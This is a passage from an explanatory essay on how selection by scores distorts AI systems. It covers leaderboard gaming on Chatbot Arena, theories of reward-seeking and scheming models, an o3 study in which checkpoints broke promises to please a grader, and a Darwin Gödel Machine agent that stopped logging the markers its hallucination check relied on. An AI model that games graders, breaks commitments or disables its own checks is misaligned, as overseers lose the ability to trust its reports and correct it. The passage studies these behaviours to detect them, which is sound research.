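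Another participant in *Brainstorming* thought that leaderboard scores would become misleading even if nobody cheated. People would keep whichever datasets raised their scores and so end up with data resembling the tests, "iteratively improving scores while subjective evaluation flat-lines". This is a fair description of specification drift in a community of developers. The Marcoroni merges show only part of this. People chose a model as a parent because it had a high score, and each merge passed its weights on to the next. But nobody measured how the descendants behaved with users over the generations, and contamination can raise a score without changing that behaviour.

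### Lineage records as a remedy

The maintainer clefourrier, replying to rishiraj, called this "a problem of metadata". People were choosing models based on leaderboard scores, when they should also have looked for proper documentation. The leaderboard already required a description and a licence for each model. But it had no good way to make people declare the parent models or training data, so the maintainers had to investigate each reported model individually.

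ajibawa-2023, in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, complained that people put great effort into fine-tuning a model, only for someone else to merge it and take the top place. The maintainers didn't want a separate leaderboard, because some merges were good. They were more interested in recording a model's level, with 0 for a pretrained model, 1 for a model fine-tuned or merged once, and so on. Another participant proposed that every model should list its parents, so that anyone could trace a fault to its origin. Hugging Face settled for a "merge" tag that authors could add voluntarily, and a staff member added it to many models by hand.

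One participant predicted that a voluntary tag would make no real difference. fblgit later reported, in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, that the makers of some top-50 entries had submitted them as unmerged, even though the entries were identified as merges in their own descriptions. The staff asked for examples and offered to flag them. The example fblgit gave wasn't contaminated, so the false label hid only how it was made.

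A complete record would have shown, on the day the suspicion arose, which models descended from Marcoroni. It would also let researchers compare a model's score with its number of descendants, which they need to do to estimate the selection term in Price's equation. But it can't show whether an ancestor was contaminated, or how much of the contamination remains after several merges. Researchers have to test the models to find that out, and a record only helps them choose which to test first.

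### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own requests instead of using fixed test questions. They see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns these votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use, but on a different scale. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the Arena under code names. The researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. These counts are approximate because models can give wrong answers about who made them. Several of the researchers work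 at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that after the 27 tests, one model entered the public leaderboard in second place. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

The dispute that followed was mostly about how much such testing can raise a score. An early simulation by Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points. LMArena, which runs the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The revised simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena's own simulation gives about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

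The figures are so far apart because they measure different things. LMArena assumed that all the variants were identical, so that the winner's lead was pure luck. Singh and colleagues let them differ. The table gives the winner's expected lead over the average of 50 variants, using the expected maximum from the best-of-$n$ calculation, the standard error of 6.3 points that they derive for 3,000 votes, and the 20-point spread in true scores that they use as an example:

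| | Identical variants | Variants with a true spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead | 14 points | 47 points |
| Part due to lucky votes | 14 points | 4 points |
| Part that would survive fresh votes | 0 points | 43 points |

LMArena is therefore right that luck adds little and fades as new votes arrive. Its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the rest of the gain is not a problem, because helping developers pick their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The technology news site The Decoder quotes LMArena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

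That defence works only as far as votes reflect what developers and users want. The 43 points in the table are a real gain in votes, but if voters like flattery, as the shop's customers like evasion, further voting won't reveal the problem.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real Arena. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. As LMArena pointed out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but it was enough to change a ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

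LMArena says its policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as capacity allows. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to strictly limit the number of private variants and permanently publish every score.

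### Training on Arena conversations

Testing on the Arena also gives companies data, because every contest sends them a visitor's request. Requests can recur word for word, as 7.3% of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 did in January 2025.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model with 7 billion weights. The copies differed only in the share of the training data that came from the Arena. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena requests:

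| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report that the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, while its general knowledge stayed about the same. They suggest that the training may have fitted the model to the Arena without improving it more broadly. LMArena replied that the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a separate test with fixed questions and an AI judge.

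MMLU is also a poor check on this claim because it consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model could become a much better conversational assistant without learning any new facts. Conversations from a different group of users would be a better test. If the gain vanished there, the model would have learned the tastes of Arena visitors in particular.

### The Llama 4 entry

Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 is the clearest case of a model tuned to win votes on LMArena. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in the more than 2,000 of its contests that LMArena published, the model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons.

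LMArena then tested the version Meta had released to the public. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it ranked below several older models and quotes a post placing it 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

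The drop in rank shows that a leaderboard score can belong to a model the public never gets. Meta hasn't published the scores of its 27 private variants, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the tuning and how much from choosing among the variants. Willison objects that letting companies keep those scores private rewards gaming and hides useful evidence about how well the companies build models.

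People at Meta chose to tune the model for votes, and the model may simply have learned a style that voters had rewarded. The emoticons therefore aren't evidence that the model itself was trying to win votes. Distinguishing these two explanations would take a test like the one with the shop's auditors, in which someone tells the model that its next judges dislike emoticons.

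## Whether models come to pursue the score itself

Selecting on a score can teach a model habits that happen to score well. It can also produce reward-seeking, in which the model acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. The grader is whatever scores the outputs, such as a reward model, a test program or a crowd of voters. Habits and reward-seeking can lead to identical answers as long as the grader keeps rewarding the same things.

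Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning a high score through actions the developers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples that separate the two. A game-playing agent that steers its boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward, so it can't be seeking reward. A coding model might see that it could cheat on its tests, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and write honest code. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and its output is what the developers wanted.

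### The behavioural selection model

The main theoretical case for expecting reward-seekers is the behavioural selection model, which treats training as a kind of natural selection inside the network. It has five premises:

1. A model's actions come from a mix of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that make some actions more probable. Many are active only in certain contexts.
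2. Training changes how much influence each pattern has, and it does so according to the results of behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that contributed to a high-scoring answer, whatever their reason for contributing.
3. A pattern therefore gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Such a pattern is "fit", in the biologist's sense.
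4. If the score is imperfect, some behaviour that violates the specification scores higher than the behaviour the developers want. The motive they intended is then less than maximally fit.
5. The result also depends on the starting model. A very fit pattern may never take hold if the starting model hardly ever uses it.

One illustrative way to measure influence is to remove a pattern $c$, say by setting some weights to zero, and see how far the model's action probabilities move in a context $x$:

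$$\text{influence}(c, x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{-c}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $\pi_{-c}$ is the model without the pattern.

A motive here is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result. The word describes how a model's actions depend on its situation. It doesn't imply feelings, a long-term plan or a distinct part of the network that represents a goal. Even "close every bracket you open" counts as a motive.

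At the shop, an assistant that follows the specification gets fewer stars only in conversations about late refunds, which are one in ten. In the others, an assistant motivated to follow the specification earns as many stars as one with any other motive.

### Three families of fit motives

An answer affects the score, the score affects which patterns training strengthens, and those patterns affect what the model does once people use it. The fit motives aim at different parts of this chain.

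**Fitness-seekers**, which include reward-seekers, aim at being selected or at something that directly causes selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it takes no unnecessary steps of reasoning. Both points apply equally to other goals close to selection, such as keeping influence over the deployed model.

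**Schemers** pursue a goal that being selected helps them achieve. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to score well in training, because the model can do little for that goal unless it is deployed. Even a model with good values is resisting correction if it games its training to stop developers from changing them.

A model with a **mixture of narrower motives** pursues several things that tend to raise the score. An assistant could have separate motives to greet customers warmly, look up the right order and reply vaguely about refunds, none of which involve ratings.

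In the idealised version of the theory, a competent model from any family gives the highest-scoring answer throughout training. One way to tell the families apart is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | Response to an honest test | Likely behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Takes the reward, even if developers will then retrain it | Keeps doing what a grader would probably reward |
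| Influence over the deployed model | Declines, to avoid retraining | Behaves well enough to stay in use |
| A long-term goal (schemer) | Declines, to avoid retraining | Tries to gain lasting power when it looks safe |
| A mixture | Depends on the mixture | Anything from business as usual to a bid for power |

It is hard to predict what a reward-seeker would do when nothing is scoring it. It might act as though it could still be in training. Schemers are the most dangerous family, since power helps with nearly any long-term goal. But selection can work against them too, because a schemer that mistakes a trap for a real chance to escape reveals itself.

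Training favours some motives only while a model's options are limited. Suppose a model's motive is to raise the reward number in the training log. If it can't edit the log, it can raise the number only by earning reward, so training strengthens the motive. Once it can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, it no longer has to do the task, and training stops favouring the motive.

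Choosing among finished models adds another stage of selection. If developers run honest tests and discard the models that fail, reward-seeking is no longer the motive most likely to survive. But the models whose behaviour is most directed at staying in use are also the least likely to fail, so many rounds of unreliable tests could remove the reward-seekers and leave schemers. Clymer and colleagues worried about hidden misalignment that tests fail to detect, but in this case the tests would also favour it.

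### Habits, starting points and reflection

Critics have long objected that reward need not become a model's goal. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the weights, strengthening whatever computation led to a good answer, and that computation may be no more than a habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept this point and call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

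The behavioural selection model can easily represent habits as mixtures. The reply to the objection is that when a model has no habit for an unfamiliar task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens its ability to work that out. Every kind of task strengthens this general ability, but each habit is strengthened only by the kind of task it applies to. For much the same reason, language models learn general patterns of text and don't just memorise passages.

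This reply depends on training being varied enough. If developers use only a few kinds of scoring, such as one reward model and one style of software test, a model could earn nearly all the reward with one narrow motive for each kind.

Another objection is that the starting model matters more than the selection. Many models finish reinforcement learning without picking up cheats that would have raised their score, because they never tried them. A model that happens to get caught cheating a few times early in training may also stop trying, and never discover a subtler cheat that works.

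The premise about starting models partly answers this. In a rough analogy with Bayesian inference, training multiplies the starting odds of two motives by how strongly it favours one over the other. If reward-seeking starts out a thousand times less probable than a set of habits, and training favours it by a factor of 100, it is still ten times less probable at the end. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to study how the starting point shapes reinforcement learning, and one of its themes is that patterns that start out common have an advantage. Training can strengthen only what a model tries, so a pattern behind 10% of its attempts gets ten times as many chances to be strengthened as one behind 1%.

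Nobody knows these starting odds well. There are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which seems to favour schemers. Critics reply that counting goals proves little without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. Pressure to reason quickly favours the other families, because a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal back to the need for a good score. If every update depends heavily on earlier ones, proponents of the model concede that it won't help much in predicting motives.

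Proponents concede even more about reflection. Much of what people want comes from culture and from thinking about their own aims, which past natural selection doesn't explain. A capable AI system with lasting memory could revise its aims in similar ways while in use. Proponents think this could become the main cause of AI motives, and they defend the model mostly for the short to medium term, when researchers can test its predictions on real training runs.

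### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt had described a grader that rewarded even numbers. On tests meant to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading the reasoning alone would miss some cases.

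Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. One model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The team's method puts the belief into the weights instead:

1. Describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and users like ordinary loops.
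2. Have a language model expand the description into about 4,600 documents for each party, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. They describe what each party prefers but not how AI models respond, so there is no behaviour to copy.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses the style.

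Let $p_1$ be how often the style appears in the copy that learned that the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, and $p_2$ how often it appears in the copy that learned the reverse. The gap is

$$p_1 - p_2.$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. If it uses comprehensions equally often in both copies, the gap is zero, no matter how often it uses them.

The opposing party is essential because when the team instilled only one party's preference in early trials, the models generalised from it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. A model that serves users could likewise treat a grader's taste as evidence of what users want.

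A rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further, so for most comparisons the team uses log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

The team measured three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping immediately. The parties considered were the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, with fictional European regulations as a control.

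### Checking the method on models with known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For instance, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

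The results for the version trained to please users were less convincing. On the other three sets of tasks, it sided slightly with the grader. The team blames weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had moved towards users. That is plausible, but documents that happened to make graders sound more persuasive than users would have a similar effect, and the team can't fully rule out such biases. A fixed bias would matter less when comparing checkpoints, because it should affect early and late ones alike.

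The method also passed a test on models that the team hadn't built. Redwood Research had trained two models to hack their rewards. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that this difference matches Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had adopted reward hacking.

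### How the o3 checkpoints changed

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one capabilities-focused o3 reinforcement learning run without safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three styles and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

The average gap in the grader's favour trended upwards over the run, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between two other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the o3 model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a coding test that involves a promise, but smaller and mixed on two of the other sets. The team doesn't know why the results differed.

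Style is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
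|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

With about 300 attempts in each condition, even the early gap is about four standard errors, so the early checkpoint was already somewhat sensitive to the grader. The standard error accounts only for chance in the sampled answers, not for differences that could appear if the team repeated the fine-tuning.

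Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed its behaviour, but learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the lying. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports for a regulator.

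These results come from a single training run without safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The team also did no comparison run with a different kind of reward. A later checkpoint might absorb the documents better, or remember more of them because it reasons for longer. The team examined these and other explanations and found none that accounted for the trend. Memory remains a concern in individual cases. In a published transcript about quotation marks, the model recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's, so it never had to choose between them.

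The first attempt to repeat the finding on another model failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. It does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind reliably makes a model seek reward.

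Some evidence from Anthropic points the other way, though it concerns models' awareness of graders more than any aim to satisfy them. According to Højmark and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

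None of these measurements can distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to avoid retraining would both follow the grader. The team deliberately chose a definition that covers both.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers usually respond to an unwanted behaviour by training on more varied tasks, so that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. This may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward keeps scoring well however varied the tasks are. Several toy models suggest that variety could even help reward-seeking spread.

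Suppose the shop trains its assistant on $N$ kinds of conversation. In each kind, the assistant can either use a habit that works only there or predict the customer's rating and act on the prediction. Both earn the same rating. The assistant chooses between them in proportion to their weights, and training adds a little weight to whichever it used. Each habit starts with a weight of 1, and rating prediction with a weight of $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

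Rating prediction has one advantage, which is that its weight $r$ is shared by all $N$ kinds of conversation. A habit with weight $h$ gains only from its own kind, which makes up $1/N$ of the training. On average,

$$\frac{dr}{dh} = \frac{r/(r+h)}{(1/N)\,h/(r+h)} = \frac{N r}{h}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \varepsilon\, h^N.$$

The two are equally strong when $h = \varepsilon^{-1/(N-1)}$. The total weight that training has added by then is $(h - \varepsilon) + N(h-1)$:

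| Kinds of conversation | Training needed for rating prediction to draw level |
|---|---|
| 1 | It never does |
| 2 | 2,998 |
| 4 | 46 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 30 | 9 |

With one kind of conversation, rating prediction always stays a thousand times weaker than the habit. With ten kinds, it catches up quickly, although it never gains the model an extra star. The example favours rating prediction because it assumes that this skill transfers perfectly between kinds of conversation and that the habits don't transfer at all.

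The forum post *Physics of RL* develops a fuller toy model of the same question. Its hypothesis is that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is rarer at the start, enough extra diversity can make it dominant by the end. The boundary between reward-seeking becoming dominant and failing to do so is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability has to be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

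*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) restates that framework, saying that rewarding a behaviour well makes it more skilful and strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of competing motives. Both effects carry over to other kinds of task to the extent that they are similar. So reasoning about graders may be clumsy at first and lose to a practised habit, then win later as the skill improves.

A more general treatment followed in December 2026 with Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework's aim is close to that of Price's equation, which splits the change in a trait into a selection term and a transmission term.

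Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework covers traits in general, so this verification doesn't show that reward-seeking is one of the traits that spread.

The toy models also don't show which general strategy benefits from varied environments. Carefully reading and following the instructions works across environments, as reward-seeking does. Variety favours reward-seeking over following the instructions only where the graders reward something else.

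The o3 study doesn't settle this, because it compared early and late checkpoints from one run. To test the effect of variety, researchers would have to train copies of one model for the same time on narrower and broader sets of tasks, then measure the gap in each copy.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. This is a form of emergent misalignment that starts with gaming a score, which can happen in ordinary reinforcement learning even if nobody trains the model on bad advice.

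Højmark and colleagues argue that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task properly. Their result with the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, which followed the grader far more than the original did, supports part of this. But a stronger tendency to seek approval doesn't fully explain misbehaviour on prompts where nothing appears to be graded. The model may instead have learned something broader about the kind of assistant it is, as models fine-tuned on bad medical advice seem to.

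How widely a model misbehaves after learning an exploit appears to depend partly on whether the exploit conflicts with what its developers seem to want. In a technique called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a particular exploit is acceptable. The model still learns to use the exploit, but the wider misbehaviour partly goes away.

The result also fits the idea of a mixture of motives, active in different contexts. One of Anthropic's models pursued reward hacks when coding but behaved well in ordinary chat, so a developer who tested it only by talking to it would have seen little wrong.

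## When drift is detected

The shop can't tell from customer ratings that its assistant has become evasive, because evasion raises the ratings. To detect drift, a developer needs a second measurement that tracks the specification, has different errors from the selection metric, and was not used to choose which variants to keep.

### A measurement with different mistakes

Suppose a variant's rating is $S = V + X$ and a second measurement on the same scale is $Q = V + Y$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ and $Y$ are errors. For simplicity, let everything be normal, with errors that are unrelated to value, equal in variance and correlated with each other by $r$. If error accounts for a share $e$ of the variance in ratings, and selection raises the average rating by $L$, then on average

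$$\Delta V = (1-e)L, \qquad \Delta Q = (1 - e + re)L.$$

The second measurement rises less than the rating by $e(1-r)L$, and this gap is the warning sign of drift. If half the variance is error ($e = 0.5$), an audit whose errors are unrelated to those in the ratings ($r = 0$) rises half as much as the ratings. An emailed survey of the same customers, with $r = 0.8$, falls short by only a tenth of the ratings' rise, which the engineers could mistake for noise, and at $r = 1$ there is no gap.

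The second measurement doesn't have to cover the whole specification. The shop could ask an auditor to read late refund conversations and count the evasive replies. If evasion starts at 5% in January and rises by 3 percentage points a month, as before, an audit of 200 conversations a month would show an increase since January of about two standard errors in March and three in April. With 2,000 conversations a month, the increase would be nearly four standard errors by February.

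### How reuse wears out a test

An audit stops being a held-out test once the engineers act on its results, even if they draw fresh conversations every time. Suppose they reject any variant that evades more than 10% of the 200 requests in its audit. A variant whose true evasion rate is 12% passes about 22% of such audits by luck. If they keep submitting variants with that same rate, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the first five passes and wrongly appears to meet the limit.

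Reusing the same test questions is worse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that statisticians can easily correct for testing many models if the list is fixed in advance. Correcting is harder when earlier results influence what the team tries next, because each new model then depends on the test questions through those results.

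An extreme example needs no knowledge of the subject at all. Someone fills in a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, submits the answers, and sees the score. They repeat this many times, reverse every answer sheet that scored below half, and take a majority vote across the sheets for each question. Every score leaks a little about the correct answers, and the vote adds up the leaks:

| Random answer sheets | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
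|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

On new questions, both methods would score 50%. A real team doesn't guess at random, but an automated search over merge recipes also uses each score to decide what to try next.

### Showing the team less

Dwork and colleagues show why short answers help keep a test reliable. If the replies so far add up to $k$ bits, the team has seen one of at most $2^k$ possible sequences of replies. If a model chosen without looking at the test has probability $\beta$ of getting a misleading score, the team's next model has probability at most $2^k\beta$ of getting one.

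With 10,000 pass-or-fail questions, a standard bound limits the chance of an error above 3 percentage points to $\beta = 2e^{-18}$, or about three in 100 million. After 20 replies of "pass" or "fail", the chance of such an error for the next model is still at most about 3%. After 25 replies, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer provides any guarantee. A score reported to a tenth of a percentage point takes about ten bits, so two such scores weaken the guarantee as much as 20 pass-or-fail replies. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary use should weaken it much less.

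Their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stretches a test much further. The team can do anything with its training data but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm:

1. The team proposes something to measure, such as the share of tasks that a variant solves.
2. The algorithm compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data.
3. If the two are close, it confirms only that, which is a single bit.
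4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added.

(In the paper's introduction, the noisy figure is the training average. This must be a slip, since the team already has that number.)

If a variant solves 82% of the training tasks and 81% of the held-out ones, the engineers learn only that the 82% roughly holds on the held-out tasks. If it solves 90% and 80%, the algorithm might return 79%, a noisy estimate of the held-out score, and the query uses up part of a limited budget. For a held-out set of $n$ independent samples, the number of questions the algorithm can answer reliably grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the number of times the team overfits is at most quadratic in $n$.

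*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler safeguard for public leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the best one so far by more than a fixed step, and rounds that score to the nearest step. Otherwise, it repeats the old best. If the step is one point and the best score is 70%, submissions that score 70.6%, 71.3%, 71.9% and 72.4% appear as 70%, 71%, 71% and 72%.

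The Ladder also blunts the voting trick. If the leaderboard starts at 50% with a step of five points, there is a better than 90% chance that none of 100 random answer sheets changes the display, so the guesser learns almost nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step, the leaderboard's error after $k$ submissions is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For a test of 1,000 questions, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the Ladder's bound by only about 14%. The bound covers the best score on the board. It doesn't promise an accurate score for every submission, so a developer who wants to see a gradual decline in some behaviour would get little help from it.

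### What happened to image classifiers

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same few public test sets without a safeguard like the Ladder. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of this reuse with new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled pictures. The new sets followed the original collection procedures as closely as possible.

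Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test. But the models' ranking barely changed, and improvements on the old tests came with larger improvements on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to quirks of the old tests, the newest models should have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the old tests.

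One likely reason the damage is small is that competing classifiers tend to get the same pictures wrong. If two models are each 75% accurate on 10,000 pictures and their mistakes are independent, luck shifts the gap between their scores by about 0.6 points. If exactly one of them is right on only 10% of the pictures, luck shifts the gap by about 0.3 points, so choosing the higher-scoring model selects less for luck.

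This result eases the worry that high scores come from luck, and it makes reused test questions a less likely explanation for misleading scores than the theory alone suggests. But these classifiers had the same task, labelling pictures correctly, in both the test and the new data. A systematic error, such as the customers' dislike of refusals, would appear again in a new batch of ratings. With language models, test questions can also leak into the training data, as some suspected had happened with Marcoroni.

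### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A model or agent can also interfere with the measurement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own software while its language model stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an earlier agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, then proposes and makes a change to its software. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

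A side experiment used this loop to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes stopped calling its tools and wrote an imaginary call and result as ordinary text. In one transcript, it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none.

To catch this, the team's software put markers in the log at every real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating the log. An agent could earn up to 2 points on each of three coding tasks, one point for not imitating the log and one for using tools in every call to the model.

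After 150 rounds, two agents stood out. One averaged 1.67 points without gaming the check, after its lineage had improved the logging and tried fixes such as deleting false tool results from the model's text. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped logging the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect any tool calls the model invented.

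The team had hidden the checking code from the agent. Zhang and colleagues report that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the code evidently wasn't enough, because the check relied on markers produced by the agent's own software, which the agent could edit. Selecting by score alone would have picked the wrong version of the agent. The archive recorded each change and its parent, so the team could see which modification had produced the perfect score.

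The main coding experiment included a better second measurement, on a benchmark that had played no part in selecting the agent. Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and its score rose from 20% to 50%. They then tested it on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. It scored 28.9%, twice the original agent's 14.2%, which means much of the improvement was real. The transfer was weaker in the other direction. An agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench problems, up from 20.0%. That is nine more problems out of 200, which could be chance.

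Both benchmarks reward working code, so neither would show a loss of refusals like the one Shao and colleagues found when software rearranged a coding agent's steps.

### Testing one release after another

Outsiders can't usually see a company's selection metric or its discarded variants, but they can test each release with the same prompts. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 professional testers write 726 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, half text only and half with images. The team sent the prompts to four models and later to their successors, and collected 82,256 ratings from people who didn't know which model had written each answer.

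An attack counted as a success if the answer contained any harmful content. The table averages the success rates for the two kinds of prompt and sets them beside the overall change that the paper reports:

| Older and newer model | Older | Newer | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 5.5% | 27% | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | under 3% | 19–20% | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 68% | 55% | −7% |
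| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 34% | 34% | −5% |

The reported changes in attack success don't match the rates the paper gives for each model. In both sets of figures, attacks became more successful against the GPT and Claude models and less successful against Pixtral, but the sizes of the changes are unreliable, and for Qwen even the direction is unclear.

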